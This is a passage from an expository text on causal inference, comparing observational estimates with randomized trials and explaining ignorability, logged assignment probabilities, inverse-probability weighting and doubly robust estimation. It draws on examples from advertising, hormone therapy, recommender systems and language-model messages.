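| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

In about three quarters of the comparisons, the double machine learning estimates differed from the experimental results by more than chance would explain. They were usually more accurate than the raw difference between exposed and unexposed users. They removed at least half of the error in more than half of the comparisons, but made it larger in roughly a fifth.

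The researchers attribute the errors more to the data than to the models. They recorded most of the covariates before the campaign began, while Facebook keeps updating its predictions and runs a new auction whenever it has a chance to show an ad. Someone who starts looking for a sofa on Wednesday may see sofa ads on Thursday and buy a sofa on Friday, but covariates recorded the previous Sunday won't show that they had started looking. Modelling this selection would require the details of every auction, which platforms seldom keep because the volume is so large, so even Facebook, which assigned the treatment, did not have the covariates it needed.

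Advertising is a hard case, though, because the effects are tiny. For final steps such as purchases, the median effect was 0.0002, or two extra responses for every 10,000 people who saw the ad. A selection bias of 0.001 would make this effect look six times as large, but it would hardly matter for a drug that raises the recovery rate by 0.20.

Search advertising has the same problem in a simpler form. A person who types "eBay" into a search engine was probably going there anyway, so a purchase after clicking an eBay ad is weak evidence that the ad was needed. Blake, Nosko and Tadelis (2015), in *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness*, ran large experiments at eBay and found that the returns from search ads were a fraction of the non-experimental estimates. Ads on searches for the brand name had no measurable short-term benefit.

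### Hormone therapy and heart disease

A well-known mismatch in medicine concerns hormone therapy after menopause. Prentice, Langer and colleagues note in *Combined postmenopausal hormone therapy and cardiovascular disease* that observational research suggested the therapy reduced coronary heart disease by 40–50%. A 1998 meta-analysis, cited in *Randomized Trials Built on Sand*, estimated that women taking estrogen and progestin together had 0.66 times the risk of other women.

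In 2002, the Women's Health Initiative reported a randomized trial of estrogen plus progestin in more than 16,000 women. The rate of coronary heart disease was 1.29 times as high with hormones as with placebo, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.02 to 1.63.

Hidden confounding could explain the disagreement, since women who asked for hormones may have been healthier, richer or more careful about their health in ways that the studies did not record. The observational studies also differed from the trial in which women they followed and when they began following them. The commentary *Point* explains that they started with women who were already taking hormones. In the trials, the therapy raised the risk of a heart attack in the first years, and the relative risk then fell. Most current users had passed those first years by the time the observational studies began.

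An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Suppose a coin flip decides which 1,000 of 2,000 women start hormones, and each group includes 100 women with vulnerable arteries, who are the only ones at risk. In the first year, 20 of the vulnerable women on hormones have a heart attack, compared with 10 of the vulnerable women not taking them. After that, hormones make no difference, and each year a tenth of the vulnerable women in each group who haven't yet had a heart attack have one.

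A trial that counts heart attacks from the start of treatment finds twice as many in the first year among women taking hormones as among those who aren't. Suppose a researcher starts a year later and enrols only women who haven't had a heart attack. In the following year, 8 of 980 users and 9 of 990 non-users have one, so the rate is 10% lower among users. The hormones protected no one, but the rate is lower because they had already caused heart attacks in some of the most vulnerable women, who were therefore missing from the study.

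There was no confounder when treatment began, because it was assigned at random. The error came from selecting women for the analysis based on something the treatment had already affected, so recording more about why women took hormones would not have fixed it.

A randomized trial in women who already had heart disease shows a similar pattern over time. According to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*, the rate of coronary events with hormones was 1.52 times the placebo rate in the first year, 0.67 times in the fourth and fifth years, and 0.99 times over the whole trial. The lower rate in the fourth and fifth years does not establish a delayed benefit, because randomizing women at entry does not guarantee balance among those who remained in the trial years later.

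Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the Nurses' Health Study, one of the observational studies that had suggested a benefit. They imitated the trial's design and grouped women by whether they started hormones, even if they later stopped. They concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the gap between the studies. *Point* describes a related result from the observational part of the Women's Health Initiative, which agreed with the trial on coronary heart disease once researchers separated women by how long they had taken hormones.

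This is good evidence that timing mattered, but it doesn't rule out hidden confounding. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* combined 26 trials and 47 observational studies published between 2000 and 2019. The observational studies still showed a 21% lower risk of heart attack among users, a benefit the trials did not show. The women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease, which may also explain part of the gap.

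### Imitating trials with health records

Imitating a trial in this way is now a standard method called target trial emulation. Researchers write down a trial's protocol, including who is eligible, which treatments it compares and when follow-up starts, and then apply it as closely as they can to existing records. This avoids errors like the late start in the hormone studies, but it doesn't make ignorability true, because doctors and patients still chose the treatments.

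Avoiding such errors can change the conclusion. A Swedish study emulated the IDEAL trial, which compared starting dialysis early with starting it late, and found almost no difference in mortality, as the trial had. More traditional analyses of the same question, which had errors in the timing of follow-up, reversed the association.

The RCT-DUPLICATE project emulated 32 randomized trials with American insurance claims. According to *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials*, the project chose trials that were relevant to regulators and whose treatments, outcomes and eligibility rules could be measured in claims data. The correlation between the trial results and the emulated results was 0.82. It was 0.93 among 16 trials that the researchers judged they had emulated closely, though they made this comparison only after the main analysis.

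*Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed a broader collection of 106 pairs from 49 studies.

| | All 106 pairs | 62 close emulations |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the two results | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Pairs that agreed within sampling error | 79% | 87% |

On average, the emulations were as favourable to treatment as the trials. However, 22 of the 106 pairs disagreed by more than the margin that chance should exceed in only 5% of pairs, or about five. Among the close emulations, 8 pairs disagreed by that much, when chance would account for about three.

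*Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies*, an earlier review of drug studies, also found good agreement on average but poor agreement in many individual comparisons. The median ratio of observational to randomized results was 0.92, yet the reviewers classed the difference as extreme in 43% of comparisons. Good average agreement is of little help to a doctor who needs the estimate for one drug and one disease to be right.

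Wang and colleagues judge whether an emulation is close by its design, including whether the records capture the outcome well and whether the drug takes a long time to work. None of their criteria measures hidden confounding. Better agreement among close emulations therefore suggests that much of the disagreement among the other emulations has causes other than hidden confounding.

For instance, two emulations in the review used American veterans' records in which 98.8% of the patients were men, compared with 66% in the original trial. If the treatment works differently in men and women, the emulations' estimates should differ from the trial's even when ignorability holds.

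Wang and colleagues go further and attribute the discrepancies primarily to such differences in design. Their regression gives this limited support, because the design features in its final model explained only about 10% of the variation in the discrepancies. Sampling error must account for some of the rest, and hidden confounding could too.

Researchers also carried out all of these emulations after the original trial had published its result, and only 17 of the 49 studies had a public protocol or registration. A team that knows the trial's result may keep adjusting its analysis until the two agree, or may never publish an emulation that disagrees.

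Wang and colleagues cite a review by Hemkens and colleagues of observational studies published before the corresponding trials. In 16 comparisons, those studies markedly overestimated how much treatment reduced mortality. They did not explicitly emulate the trials, so they could have performed worse because their designs were weaker as well as because the researchers had no trial results to match.

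An observational estimate can match a trial's result by accident, even when both were produced honestly. In the hidden-severity example, the estimate from the hospital's records is that the drug raises recovery by 0.20, when it actually lowers it by 0.10. Suppose another hospital runs a trial on patients with a different form of the illness, for whom the drug does raise recovery by 0.20. The two results match, but the first hospital's estimate is wrong by 0.30 for its own patients.

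Agreement in one setting is also limited evidence of agreement in another. In RCT-DUPLICATE, researchers deliberately chose trials that they had a good chance of imitating, and 93% of the pairs in the 2026 review concerned drugs. In most of those pairs, both groups of patients received an active treatment. Two patients on rival drugs for the same disease each had a doctor who thought they needed treatment, so they may well be more alike than a treated patient and an untreated one. Wang and colleagues found no clear link between agreement and the quality of the comparison treatment, however, so this advantage may be smaller than it sounds. The hospital's 1,000 patients received either the drug or nothing, and the doctor may have decided who got it by watching them breathe, so a high correlation across other drug trials is weak evidence that the doctor's choice was ignorable.

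## How does ignorability differ from knowing the historical assignment policy?

A historical assignment policy is an assignment mechanism stated as a rule that gives each person's probability of treatment. In machine learning it is usually called the logging policy or the behavior policy. Ignorability is an assumption about this rule that an analyst can make while knowing almost nothing else about it. An analyst who knows the policy may not need the assumption. For example, if a hospital knew exactly how it had decided who got a drug, nobody would have to guess whether the doctor's choice was ignorable.

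### What a trial provides

Rosenbaum and Rubin point out two differences between a randomized trial and an observational study. In a trial, the researchers know the propensity score because they chose it, while in an observational study an analyst nearly always has to estimate it. The researchers in a trial also know that X includes everything that both influenced the assignment and might be related to the outcome, so they know that treatment is independent of the potential outcomes given X. In an observational study, usually nobody knows this.

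Rubin (1978), in *Bayesian Inference for Causal Effects*, described ignorable mechanisms as "known probabilistic functions of recorded values". The 1983 definition drops "known" and requires only that the independence holds, whether or not anyone can say why. This made the idea usable for observational studies. It also means that a claim of ignorability can rest on facts about a trial's design or on a guess about how a doctor chose treatments.

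An analyst might know the propensity score, what the treatment decisions depended on, or every patient's true assignment probability. Knowing the propensity score does not remove hidden confounding, but it is easy to confuse with the other two kinds of knowledge because all three concern the chance of treatment.

### Knowing the propensity score

In the hidden-severity world, the hospital's propensity score of 0.5 averages over treatment probabilities of 0.8 for mild cases and 0.2 for severe ones, so weighting by it gives an estimated effect of +0.20 when the true effect is −0.10. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) makes the same point about long sequences of decisions. We can learn from the data only the behavior policy averaged over the hidden variable, which is not enough to determine how well another policy would do.

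The problem can arise even when a random device assigns every treatment. *Randomization does not imply unconfoundedness* (Sävje, 2021) gives an example in which everyone has an outcome of 0 without the treatment and half would have an outcome of 1 with it, so the ATE is 0.50. The device treats the people who would benefit with probability 1/2 and everyone else with probability 3/4. The propensity score is 5/8, which is nobody's actual chance of treatment. Only 40% of the treated benefit, so the raw difference in mean outcomes is 0.40, and weighting by the propensity score also gives 0.40.

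Some datasets include a column of assignment probabilities. One standard check is whether the inverse-probability weights average 1. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) shows that this check passes even when someone estimated the probabilities from the data and left out a confounder. In the hospital example, giving each of the 500 treated patients a weight of 1/0.5 produces a total of 1,000, an average of 1 across all 1,000 patients. The true probabilities give the same total, 400/0.8 + 100/0.2 = 1,000. An analyst therefore has to find out where the column came from.

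### Knowing what the decisions depended on

If the analyst knows that treatment depended only on X and chance, then the analyst knows that ignorability holds. For example, a nurse may have looked up each patient's age group and drawn a ticket from that group's box to decide who was treated. The analyst doesn't need to know how many tickets in each box assigned treatment, since the probabilities can be estimated from the records, though with some statistical error.

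Researchers can know an assignment policy without having designed it. Titiunik (2020), in *Natural Experiments*, describes American state senates that use lotteries to decide whether senators serve two or four years after new district boundaries take effect. In one procedure, each senator drew a slip of paper marked "2" or "4" from a bowl. Titiunik used these lotteries to study how term length affects senators' work. The states had designed the lotteries, but the rules were known and ensured that a senator's prospects had no influence on the draw.

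Copenhagen's experiment with local government in 1996 had no such rule. Officials chose four of the city's fifteen districts to run their own administrations, aiming for a group representative of the city. This may well have produced comparable districts, but nobody can say what chance each district had of being chosen, or what else the officials considered.

An unpredictable process can still produce groups that differ systematically. Titiunik imagines someone pointing a fan at a stack of applications and giving the treatment to the applicants whose sheets fall on the floor. If the stack is in alphabetical order and the top sheets blow off more easily, the two groups will differ in their surnames, and therefore probably in ethnicity and traits related to it. A fixed rule can also look random. A farmer might always plant the same crop on plots at the edge of the property, and an observer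 who didn't record where the plots were would see no pattern.

Ignorability can also hold without random assignment. For example, the pharmacy might run out of the drug on alternate days, so that a patient's day of arrival completely determines whether they get it. Sävje constructs a case like this but still recommends scepticism about deterministic assignment, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that the groups will be balanced.

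### A log of the true probabilities

Now suppose that a computer made the decisions in the hidden-severity world. It measured each patient's breathing, gave mild cases a 0.8 chance of the drug and severe cases a 0.2 chance, and drew a random number. It saved the probability but not the breathing measurement. The analyst has never heard of severity and sees only this log:

| Logged chance of the drug | Treatment | Patients | Recovered | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
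|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Drug | 400 | 280 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 350 |
| 0.2 | Drug | 100 | 20 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 100 |
| 0.8 | No drug | 100 | 80 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 400 |
| 0.2 | No drug | 400 | 120 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 150 |

The weighted recovery rate is (350 + 100)/1,000 = 0.45 with the drug and (400 + 150)/1,000 = 0.55 without it. The difference is −0.10, the true ATE.

The balancing-score theorem explains why this works. The computer assigned treatment using only severity and chance, so treatment would be ignorable given severity if the records included it. The logged probability is the propensity score for the recorded covariates plus severity, and by the theorem, treatment is also ignorable given that score alone. The probability reveals who is severe in this example, but it doesn't need to. The method would also work if the computer had combined twenty measurements into one number and saved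 only that number.

Sävje gives a direct proof. Let P be a person's true assignment probability. Then

E[ T·Y / P ] = E[ (Y(1)/P) · E[T | P, Y(1)] ] = E[Y(1)]

The last step holds because E[T | P, Y(1)] is P, whatever determined P. The corresponding proof for the propensity score requires ignorability at this step. In Sävje's example, weighting by the actual probabilities of 1/2 and 3/4 gives the correct ATE of 0.50, even though those probabilities depend directly on the potential outcomes.

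Confounded assignment can even make an estimate more precise if the treatment probabilities are known. Suppose half of the people would score 2 with a treatment, the other half would score 6, and everyone would score 0 without it. If a coin flip decides who gets it, each treated person counts as either 2/0.5 = 4 or 6/0.5 = 12. If the first half are instead treated with probability 0.25 and the second half with probability 0.75, each treated person counts as 2/0.25 = 6/0.75 = 8. The estimate then varies only with the number of people treated, and its variance is a third lower. Setting the probabilities this way requires knowing the outcomes in advance, but Sävje suggests that reasonable guesses could capture some of the gain.

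Records of true assignment probabilities come mostly from lotteries and software. A doctor who recalls being "80% sure" about a patient has not supplied such a probability, because no random draw with that probability followed.

### Where a known policy falls short

A fully known policy can be deterministic. Suppose the hospital gives the drug only to patients who score at least 50 on a blood test, and to all of them. Patients with the same score all get the same treatment, so among them treatment can't be related to the potential outcomes, and ignorability holds given the score. But overlap fails at every score, because no score has both treated and untreated patients.

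Studies that use such a cutoff are called regression discontinuity designs. Patients who score 49.9 and 50.1 should be nearly identical apart from the drug. If recovery would otherwise change smoothly with the score, any jump in recovery at 50 is the effect of the drug on patients near the cutoff. *Algorithm as Experiment* (Narita and Yata, 2021) extends this idea to software and treats any known decision rule with a cutoff or a random element as an experiment.

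The ATE also covers patients far from the cutoff, so identifying it requires extrapolation. *What Makes Treatment Effects Identifiable?* (Cai, Kalavasis et al., 2025) reports that earlier work could identify the ATE in these designs only by assuming that average outcomes follow straight lines. It proves that average outcomes need only be polynomial functions of the covariates. A polynomial known exactly on any interval is known everywhere, so the outcomes of treated patients with scores above 50 determine how patients with a score of 20 would have responded to the drug. However, no patient with a score of 20 took the drug, so the data can't show whether the polynomial holds there.

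People also may not take the treatment they were assigned. Suppose that in the hidden-severity world, the hospital offers the drug to 500 patients chosen by coin flip, of whom 250 are mild cases and 250 are severe. All the mild cases take it, but only 100 of the severe ones do, because the others feel too ill.

| | Patients | Recovered | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 350 | 195 | 0.56 |
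| Did not take it | 650 | 320 | 0.49 |
| Were offered the drug | 500 | 240 | 0.48 |
| Were not offered it | 500 | 275 | 0.55 |

Comparing patients by whether they took the drug makes it look helpful, because severe cases were less likely to take it. Cai and colleagues note that non-compliance can violate ignorability even in a randomized trial. Because a coin flip determined who was offered the drug, comparing patients who were offered it with those who weren't correctly shows that the offer lowered the recovery rate by 0.07.

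The log may also be wrong. If it listed chances of 0.7 and 0.3 instead of the true 0.8 and 0.2, the weighted recovery rates would be 0.47 with the drug and 0.44 without it, so a harmful drug would look slightly helpful. An analyst could detect this error, because 80% of the patients with a logged chance of 0.7 got the drug. But if the log listed 0.5 for everyone, it would match the overall share of treated patients, so the analyst would have no reason to suspect it.

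Saving the probability when the system makes the decision is safer than reconstructing it later, because the software may have changed by then. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes a system built this way, the Decision Service, which records each decision as it happens and adds the outcome once it is known.

### Learning from logged decisions

Websites that choose news stories or advertisements make millions of such decisions. Machine-learning researchers call the data in their logs bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. A gambler sees the payout only from the machine they played. Likewise, the log records whether a user clicked on the story they saw, but not whether they would have clicked on a different one. This is the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference with thousands of possible treatments instead of two.

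Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, study logs that include the probability of each choice. For every decision i, the log contains the user's features xᵢ, the chosen item yᵢ, the result δᵢ, and the probability pᵢ with which the old policy chose that item. If a new policy h would choose the same item with probability h(yᵢ | xᵢ), an estimate of its average result is

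(1/n) · Σ δᵢ · h(yᵢ | xᵢ) / pᵢ

The formula gives more weight to results for items that the new policy would choose more often than the old one did. Applying it to the log with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gives a recovery rate of 0.45 for treating everyone and 0.55 for treating no one.

The estimate is unbiased but can be very noisy. An item that the old policy showed with a probability of 0.001 can get a weight of 1,000, so a single click may change the answer. Swaminathan and Joachims cap the weights, which makes the estimate steadier but introduces some bias. When many new policies are compared, those that differ most from the old one have the noisiest estimates, so the policy with the highest estimate may come first only by chance. Swaminathan and Joachims therefore subtract a penalty for noise from each estimate before choosing a policy.

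None of this helps if the old policy never showed some of the items. Swaminathan and Joachims point out that it is then easy to construct examples where even unlimited data do not lead to the best policy.

Strehl et al. (2010), in *Learning from Logged Implicit Exploration Data*, work with logs that don't include the old policy's probability of choosing each advertisement. That policy may not even have been random. They estimate the probabilities from how often each advertisement appeared on each web page. If a company always showed ad A on a page on Monday and ad B on Tuesday, they treat the choice as a coin flip, which is reasonable if Monday's visitors resemble Tuesday's.

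Very small estimated probabilities would again produce very large weights, so the method replaces any probability below a chosen floor with the floor. A floor of 0.05, for instance, keeps every weight at 20 or less. The floor makes the method undervalue policies that pick rarely shown ads, which is safer than overvaluing them.

Strehl and colleagues tried this on a month of data from an advertising company, with 35 million page visits for training and 19 million for testing. With a floor of 0.01, their learned policy had an estimated click rate of 1.93%, compared with 1.54% for choosing at random among the ads that had appeared on the page. The company's own choices had a click rate of 2.13%, but that figure isn't directly comparable, partly because the floor lowers the estimates for new policies. The results therefore show that the method learned something useful, but not that it would have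 improved on the company's system.

The estimated frequencies can be wrong when the available ads change. Suppose ad A's budget ran out on Monday night, so only ad B could appear on Tuesday. Over the two days B has a frequency of 1/2, but on Tuesday its actual probability was 1. Weighting Tuesday's clicks by the inverse of the frequency would double B's apparent success that day.

A more basic limit is that the old policy must depend only on the recorded input, in this case the web page. Strehl and colleagues assume this condition, which is ignorability, in their mathematical set-up. They prove that the error is small when the estimated probabilities are accurate and the new policy avoids rarely shown ads. The probability of 0.5 in the hospital example is just as accurate, but using it still gives the wrong effect. The ad estimates could be wrong for the same reason if the company had also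 used visitors' past clicks to choose ads and left those clicks out of the log.

For these reasons, Aronow, Robins and colleagues recommend in *Nonparametric identification is not enough, but randomized controlled trials are* (2021) that companies record the assignment probabilities. Analysts often know what information a recommendation system uses but not how the system turns it into probabilities. Saving that whole function may be impractical, but saving each sampled person's probability is enough.

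### Recommenders and chatbots

Many systems never calculate these probabilities. They draw an item from a huge catalogue without working out how likely it was, and a chatbot's answer may be one that it will never give again. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, propose a log that suits such systems. Because the systems choose partly at random, each choice is an experiment on one user, which they call a micro experiment. They ask companies to log two additional items:

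- at least one piece of content that the system could have shown the user but didn't, and
- the probability of the unshown content divided by the probability of the shown content.

In the running example, a language model writes two pitches asking a particular person to approve a loan, and the system sends one of them at random. The researcher wants to know whether concrete pitches work better than vague ones.

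Suppose 1,000 generous people approve 60% of loans and 1,000 reluctant people approve 20%, whatever the pitch. The model has learned to write concrete pitches for generous people, but nobody recorded who is generous.

| The two pitches | Who gets them | Approvals after a concrete pitch | Approvals after a vague pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both concrete | 800 generous | 480 of 800 | – |
| One of each | 200 generous, 200 reluctant | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 |
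| Both vague | 800 reluctant | – | 160 of 800 |
| All | 2,000 people | 560 of 1,000 | 240 of 1,000 |

The approval rate is 0.56 after a concrete pitch and 0.24 after a vague one, although concreteness has no effect. Among people for whom the model wrote one pitch of each kind, the rate is 0.40 after either kind, which correctly indicates no effect. Chance decided which pitch these people saw, so generous people are equally common in both groups. The comparison has to exclude people whose two pitches were of the same kind, because chance could not have changed the kind they saw.

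If the system favours one of the two pitches, the analyst weights each outcome by one over the probability of picking the shown pitch from that pair. The analyst can calculate this probability from the logged ratio alone. If the unshown pitch was a third as likely as the shown one, the shown pitch had a probability of 3/4 within the pair, so its outcome gets a weight of 4/3.

The unshown pitch is also a negative control, since a pitch that nobody saw can't affect the decision. Among people who saw a vague pitch, 40% approved the loan when the unshown pitch was concrete, but 20% did when the unshown pitch was also vague. This gap shows that the model wrote different pitches for different kinds of people.

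The method estimates the combined effect of concreteness and the other differences that come with it. For example, concrete pitches may also tell fewer stories or make the reader feel less guilty. Athey and colleagues describe the estimate as the effect of concrete content as the system produces it. That is useful to a company deciding whether to send the more concrete of two pitches, but less so to a psychologist who wants to isolate concreteness. The estimate also covers only people to whom the system might have sent either kind of pitch.

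Some companies let users of their language models see the probability of each response. The analyst can then request a second, unshown response and calculate the ratio, at about twice the cost. Where the probabilities aren't available, Athey and colleagues suggest rerunning the model on the same prompt until it has produced a set number of responses of the same kind as the one shown. If it takes 20 runs to get five concrete pitches, the weight for a concrete pitch is 20/5 = 4. Weights calculated this way are correct on average, whereas fixing the number of runs in advance tends to make them too large.

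These reruns must use the same model version, prompt and settings as the original. Athey and colleagues propose checking that where 70% of the reruns produce a concrete pitch, about 70% of the people received one. A mismatch would show that the reruns differ from the original system. A match is weaker evidence, because the original system may have used something about the person that the reruns leave out. For example, if half the population is generous and half is reluctant, the original system could have sent concrete pitches to 80% of the generous people and 20% of the reluctant ones. Reruns that produced concrete pitches half the time for everyone would still match the overall rate of 50%.

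## If ignorability holds, what is lost by having to estimate the assignment probabilities?

If ignorability and overlap hold but nobody recorded the treatment probabilities, unlimited data would still determine the ATE. With a finite sample, an analyst must estimate either the propensity score or the recovery rates at each value of X. These functions are harder to estimate the more complicated they are, and ignorability does not limit how complicated they can be.

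In the hidden-severity world, the drug lowers the recovery rate by 0.10 but appears to raise it by 0.20. Suppose the hospital there did record severity, but only through a blood reading with a million possible values. Half of the values occur only in mild cases and half only in severe ones, with no pattern to which is which. Treatment is then ignorable given the reading. With many patients at every value, an analyst could compare treated and untreated patients with the same reading and would find −0.10. But among 1,000 patients, probably no two share a reading, so the analyst can't make that comparison. Pooling all the patients gives +0.20, the same as if severity had not been recorded.

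### No sample is large enough for every case

Statisticians call an estimator consistent if its error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. (This is unrelated to the consistency assumption about treatments.) It is uniformly consistent if we can also specify in advance a sample size that is large enough in every case the assumptions allow. A billion patients would be enough for a million blood readings, but too few for a trillion readings.

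Robins and Ritov (1997), in *Toward a curse of dimensionality appropriate (CODA) asymptotic theory for semi-parametric models*, proved that this problem is general. In the version Aronow and colleagues set out, no estimator of the ATE is uniformly consistent when X includes a continuous covariate and the analyst assumes ignorability and overlap but nothing about the shape of the functions.

Ritov, Bickel and colleagues (2014), in *The Bayesian Analysis of Complex, High-Dimensional Models*, give a short proof that needs only one covariate. Divide its range into very narrow bins. In half of them, scattered without a pattern, patients have a 3/4 chance of getting the drug, and in the other half a 1/4 chance. Now compare two worlds:

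- In the flat world, 5/8 of the patients in every bin would recover with the drug.
- In the linked world, the chance of recovering with the drug equals the chance of getting it, so it is 3/4 in some bins and 1/4 in the others.

If everyone took the drug, 5/8 would recover in the flat world and 1/2 in the linked one. A patient who is alone in a bin has a 1/2 chance of getting the drug in both worlds. The chance of getting it and recovering is 1/2 × 5/8 = 5/16 in the flat world. In the linked world, the chance is the average of 3/4 × 3/4 and 1/4 × 1/4, which is also 5/16. A sample with at most one patient per bin therefore looks the same in both worlds, and no estimate can be close to both 5/8 and 1/2. A bigger sample would put several patients in some bins, but for any sample size there are bins narrow enough to prevent this.

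We could tell the two worlds apart if the true assignment probabilities had been recorded. Among treated patients whose recorded probability of treatment was 3/4, the recovery rate is 5/8 in the flat world and 3/4 in the linked one.

### The simulation with narrow bins

Aronow and colleagues simulated a case like this. The covariate is a random number between 0 and 1, and that range is divided into 100 bins for every person in the sample, so a sample of 10,000 has a million bins. The chance of treatment alternates between 0.1 and 0.9 from one bin to the next, and so does the chance of recovery, the good outcome. The treatment has no effect on anyone.

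On average, 1,000 people divide up like this:

| Chance of treatment | Treated? | People | Recovered | Weight | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | 450 | 405 | 1/0.9 | 450 |
| 0.1 | Yes | 50 | 5 | 1/0.1 | 50 |
| 0.9 | No | 50 | 45 | 1/0.1 | 450 |
| 0.1 | No | 450 | 45 | 1/0.9 | 50 |

An analyst who can't distinguish the bins finds that 410 of the 500 treated people and 90 of the 500 untreated people recovered, an apparent effect of 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. Weighting by the known probabilities gives a recovery rate of 500/1,000 both with and without treatment, a difference of zero.

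An analyst who suspected strict alternation could find it, but in the proof the high and low bins are scattered at random, which leaves no pattern to find. No doctor prescribes like this, but Aronow and colleagues think that software can come close. A recommendation system takes in a huge number of facts about each user, and a slight change in them may greatly change what it shows.

### What known probabilities guarantee

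Weighting by known probabilities works however jagged the functions are. Survey statisticians call the result the Horvitz–Thompson estimator. It is correct on average at every sample size, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of people.

It also comes with an honest confidence interval, one that covers the truth at least as often as it is supposed to in every allowed world. To estimate the mean of Y(1), each treated person who recovers contributes one over their probability of treatment, and everyone else contributes zero. If no probability is below δ, every contribution lies between 0 and 1/δ. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of such quantities can stray from its expected value, and it gives the interval

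estimate ± √( ln(2/α) / (2nδ²) )

where α is the permitted chance of missing the truth. With n = 10,000, δ = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is √(3.69/200), or ±0.136. For the ATE it is about ±0.27, because contributions can then lie anywhere between −10 and +10.

Guaranteeing coverage makes the interval much wider. In the narrow-bin simulation, the usual approximate interval for the mean of Y(1) would be only ±0.017. With 1,000 people, the guaranteed interval is ±0.43, which is too wide to be much use for a recovery rate. But it does narrow as the sample grows. Robins and Ritov show that a statistician who ignores the assignment probabilities cannot produce intervals that both shrink towards zero width and cover the truth at least 95% of the time over a lifetime of analysing trials.

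Aronow and colleagues compared eleven estimators, repeating each set-up 500 times. Besides the narrow bins, they tried a gentle logistic curve and a smooth wave. They report that estimators using the true probabilities had much lower errors at every sample size. With the narrow bins, plain weighting had a typical error of 0.028 with 1,000 people and 0.0027 with 100,000. (Their table labels these as errors in the ATE, but the numbers match the error in the mean of Y(1).)

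Part of the gap is due to the choice of method, not the theorem. Some estimators that used random forests, a flexible machine-learning method, to estimate the probabilities did badly even on the logistic curve, where an ordinary logistic regression has exactly the right form. A better choice of method would have avoided those failures.

### What smoothness and sparsity buy

The theorem rules out success without further assumptions, so analysts make some. The most common is smoothness, which means that people with similar covariates have similar chances of treatment and recovery. An untreated patient aged 61.3 can then stand in for a treated one aged 61.4.

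A function has smoothness of order a if moving a distance h changes it by at most a constant times hᵃ, so a lower order allows a rougher function. At order 1/4, with a constant of 1, a step of 0.0001 can change the function by as much as 0.1. Ritov and colleagues cite a result for a model with one covariate and the same treatment effect for everyone. The effect can be estimated efficiently, with an error that shrinks like 1/√n, if and only if the orders of the outcome function and the propensity score add up to more than 1/2. The outcome function can therefore be very rough if the propensity score is smooth enough, and vice versa.

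With many covariates, this helps less, because nobody has close neighbours. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, imagines a million points scattered evenly in a 100-dimensional ball of radius 1. A typical point's nearest neighbour is likely to be more than 1 away, farther than the centre of the ball. Borrowing outcomes from such distant neighbours works only if the functions are extremely smooth.

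When there are many covariates, an alternative is to assume sparsity, meaning that only a few of them matter, although the analyst need not know which. If only 5 of 300 recorded risk factors affect both treatment and recovery, the problem is much closer to one with 5 covariates than to one with 300.

Both assumptions are plausible for many medical decisions, but we may not be able to tell from the sample when they fail. In the narrow-bin simulation, a chart of treatment against the covariate would show a perfectly smooth, flat line at 0.5.

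### Two models and one correction

Doubly robust estimators make less demanding use of such assumptions. They combine a model of the outcome with a model of treatment. Let g(X) be the predicted recovery rate with the drug and ê(X) the estimated propensity score. Each person contributes

g(X) + T·(Y − g(X)) / ê(X)

The first term is the prediction. The second corrects it, using the errors that the prediction made for treated people, weighted to represent everyone. If μ(X) is the true recovery rate with the drug and e(X) the true score, the bias from errors in the two models is

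E[ (μ(X) − g(X)) · (e(X)/ê(X) − 1) ]

The bias is zero if either model is right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust. When both are slightly wrong, their errors multiply. If the predictions are off by at most 0.1 and the estimated scores by at most a tenth of their own value, the bias is at most 0.01, which is similar in size to the sampling error with 10,000 people.

Suppose the hospital had recorded severity in plain form, and mild and severe cases were equally common. With the drug, 0.7 of mild cases and 0.2 of severe ones recover, so the mean is 0.45. An analyst's outcome model predicts 0.6 and 0.2, which gives a mean of 0.40. The treatment model estimates the chances of treatment as 0.7 for mild cases and 0.3 for severe ones, but the true chances are 0.8 and 0.2. Weighting by the estimated chances gives 0.467. The doubly robust estimate, which combines the two models,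 is 0.457, closer to the true mean than either of the other estimates.

Combining two models doesn't protect the estimate when both miss the same thing. In the narrow-bin simulation, the outcome model predicts that everyone's outcome under treatment is 0.82, and the treatment model gives everyone a propensity score of 0.5. The outcome model has its largest errors in the bins where treatment was rare, so the combined estimate is still 0.82 instead of 0.50.

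When the assignment probabilities are known, the second factor in the bias formula is zero, so even a badly wrong outcome model does not bias the estimate. Aronow and colleagues prove that this holds if the analyst fits the model on different people from those it is applied to. The only benefit of a good model is then greater precision. With 1,000 people, adjusting by random forest in this way reduced the error from 0.025 to 0.023 on the logistic curve, but raised it from 0.028 to 0.034 with the narrow bins.

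### Why estimated probabilities can beat true ones

Two older results seem to contradict this. In 1998, the economist Jinyong Hahn showed that knowing the propensity score does not lower the smallest variance an estimator of the ATE can achieve in large samples. In 2003, Hirano, Imbens and Ridder showed that weighting by estimated scores can be more precise than weighting by the true ones.

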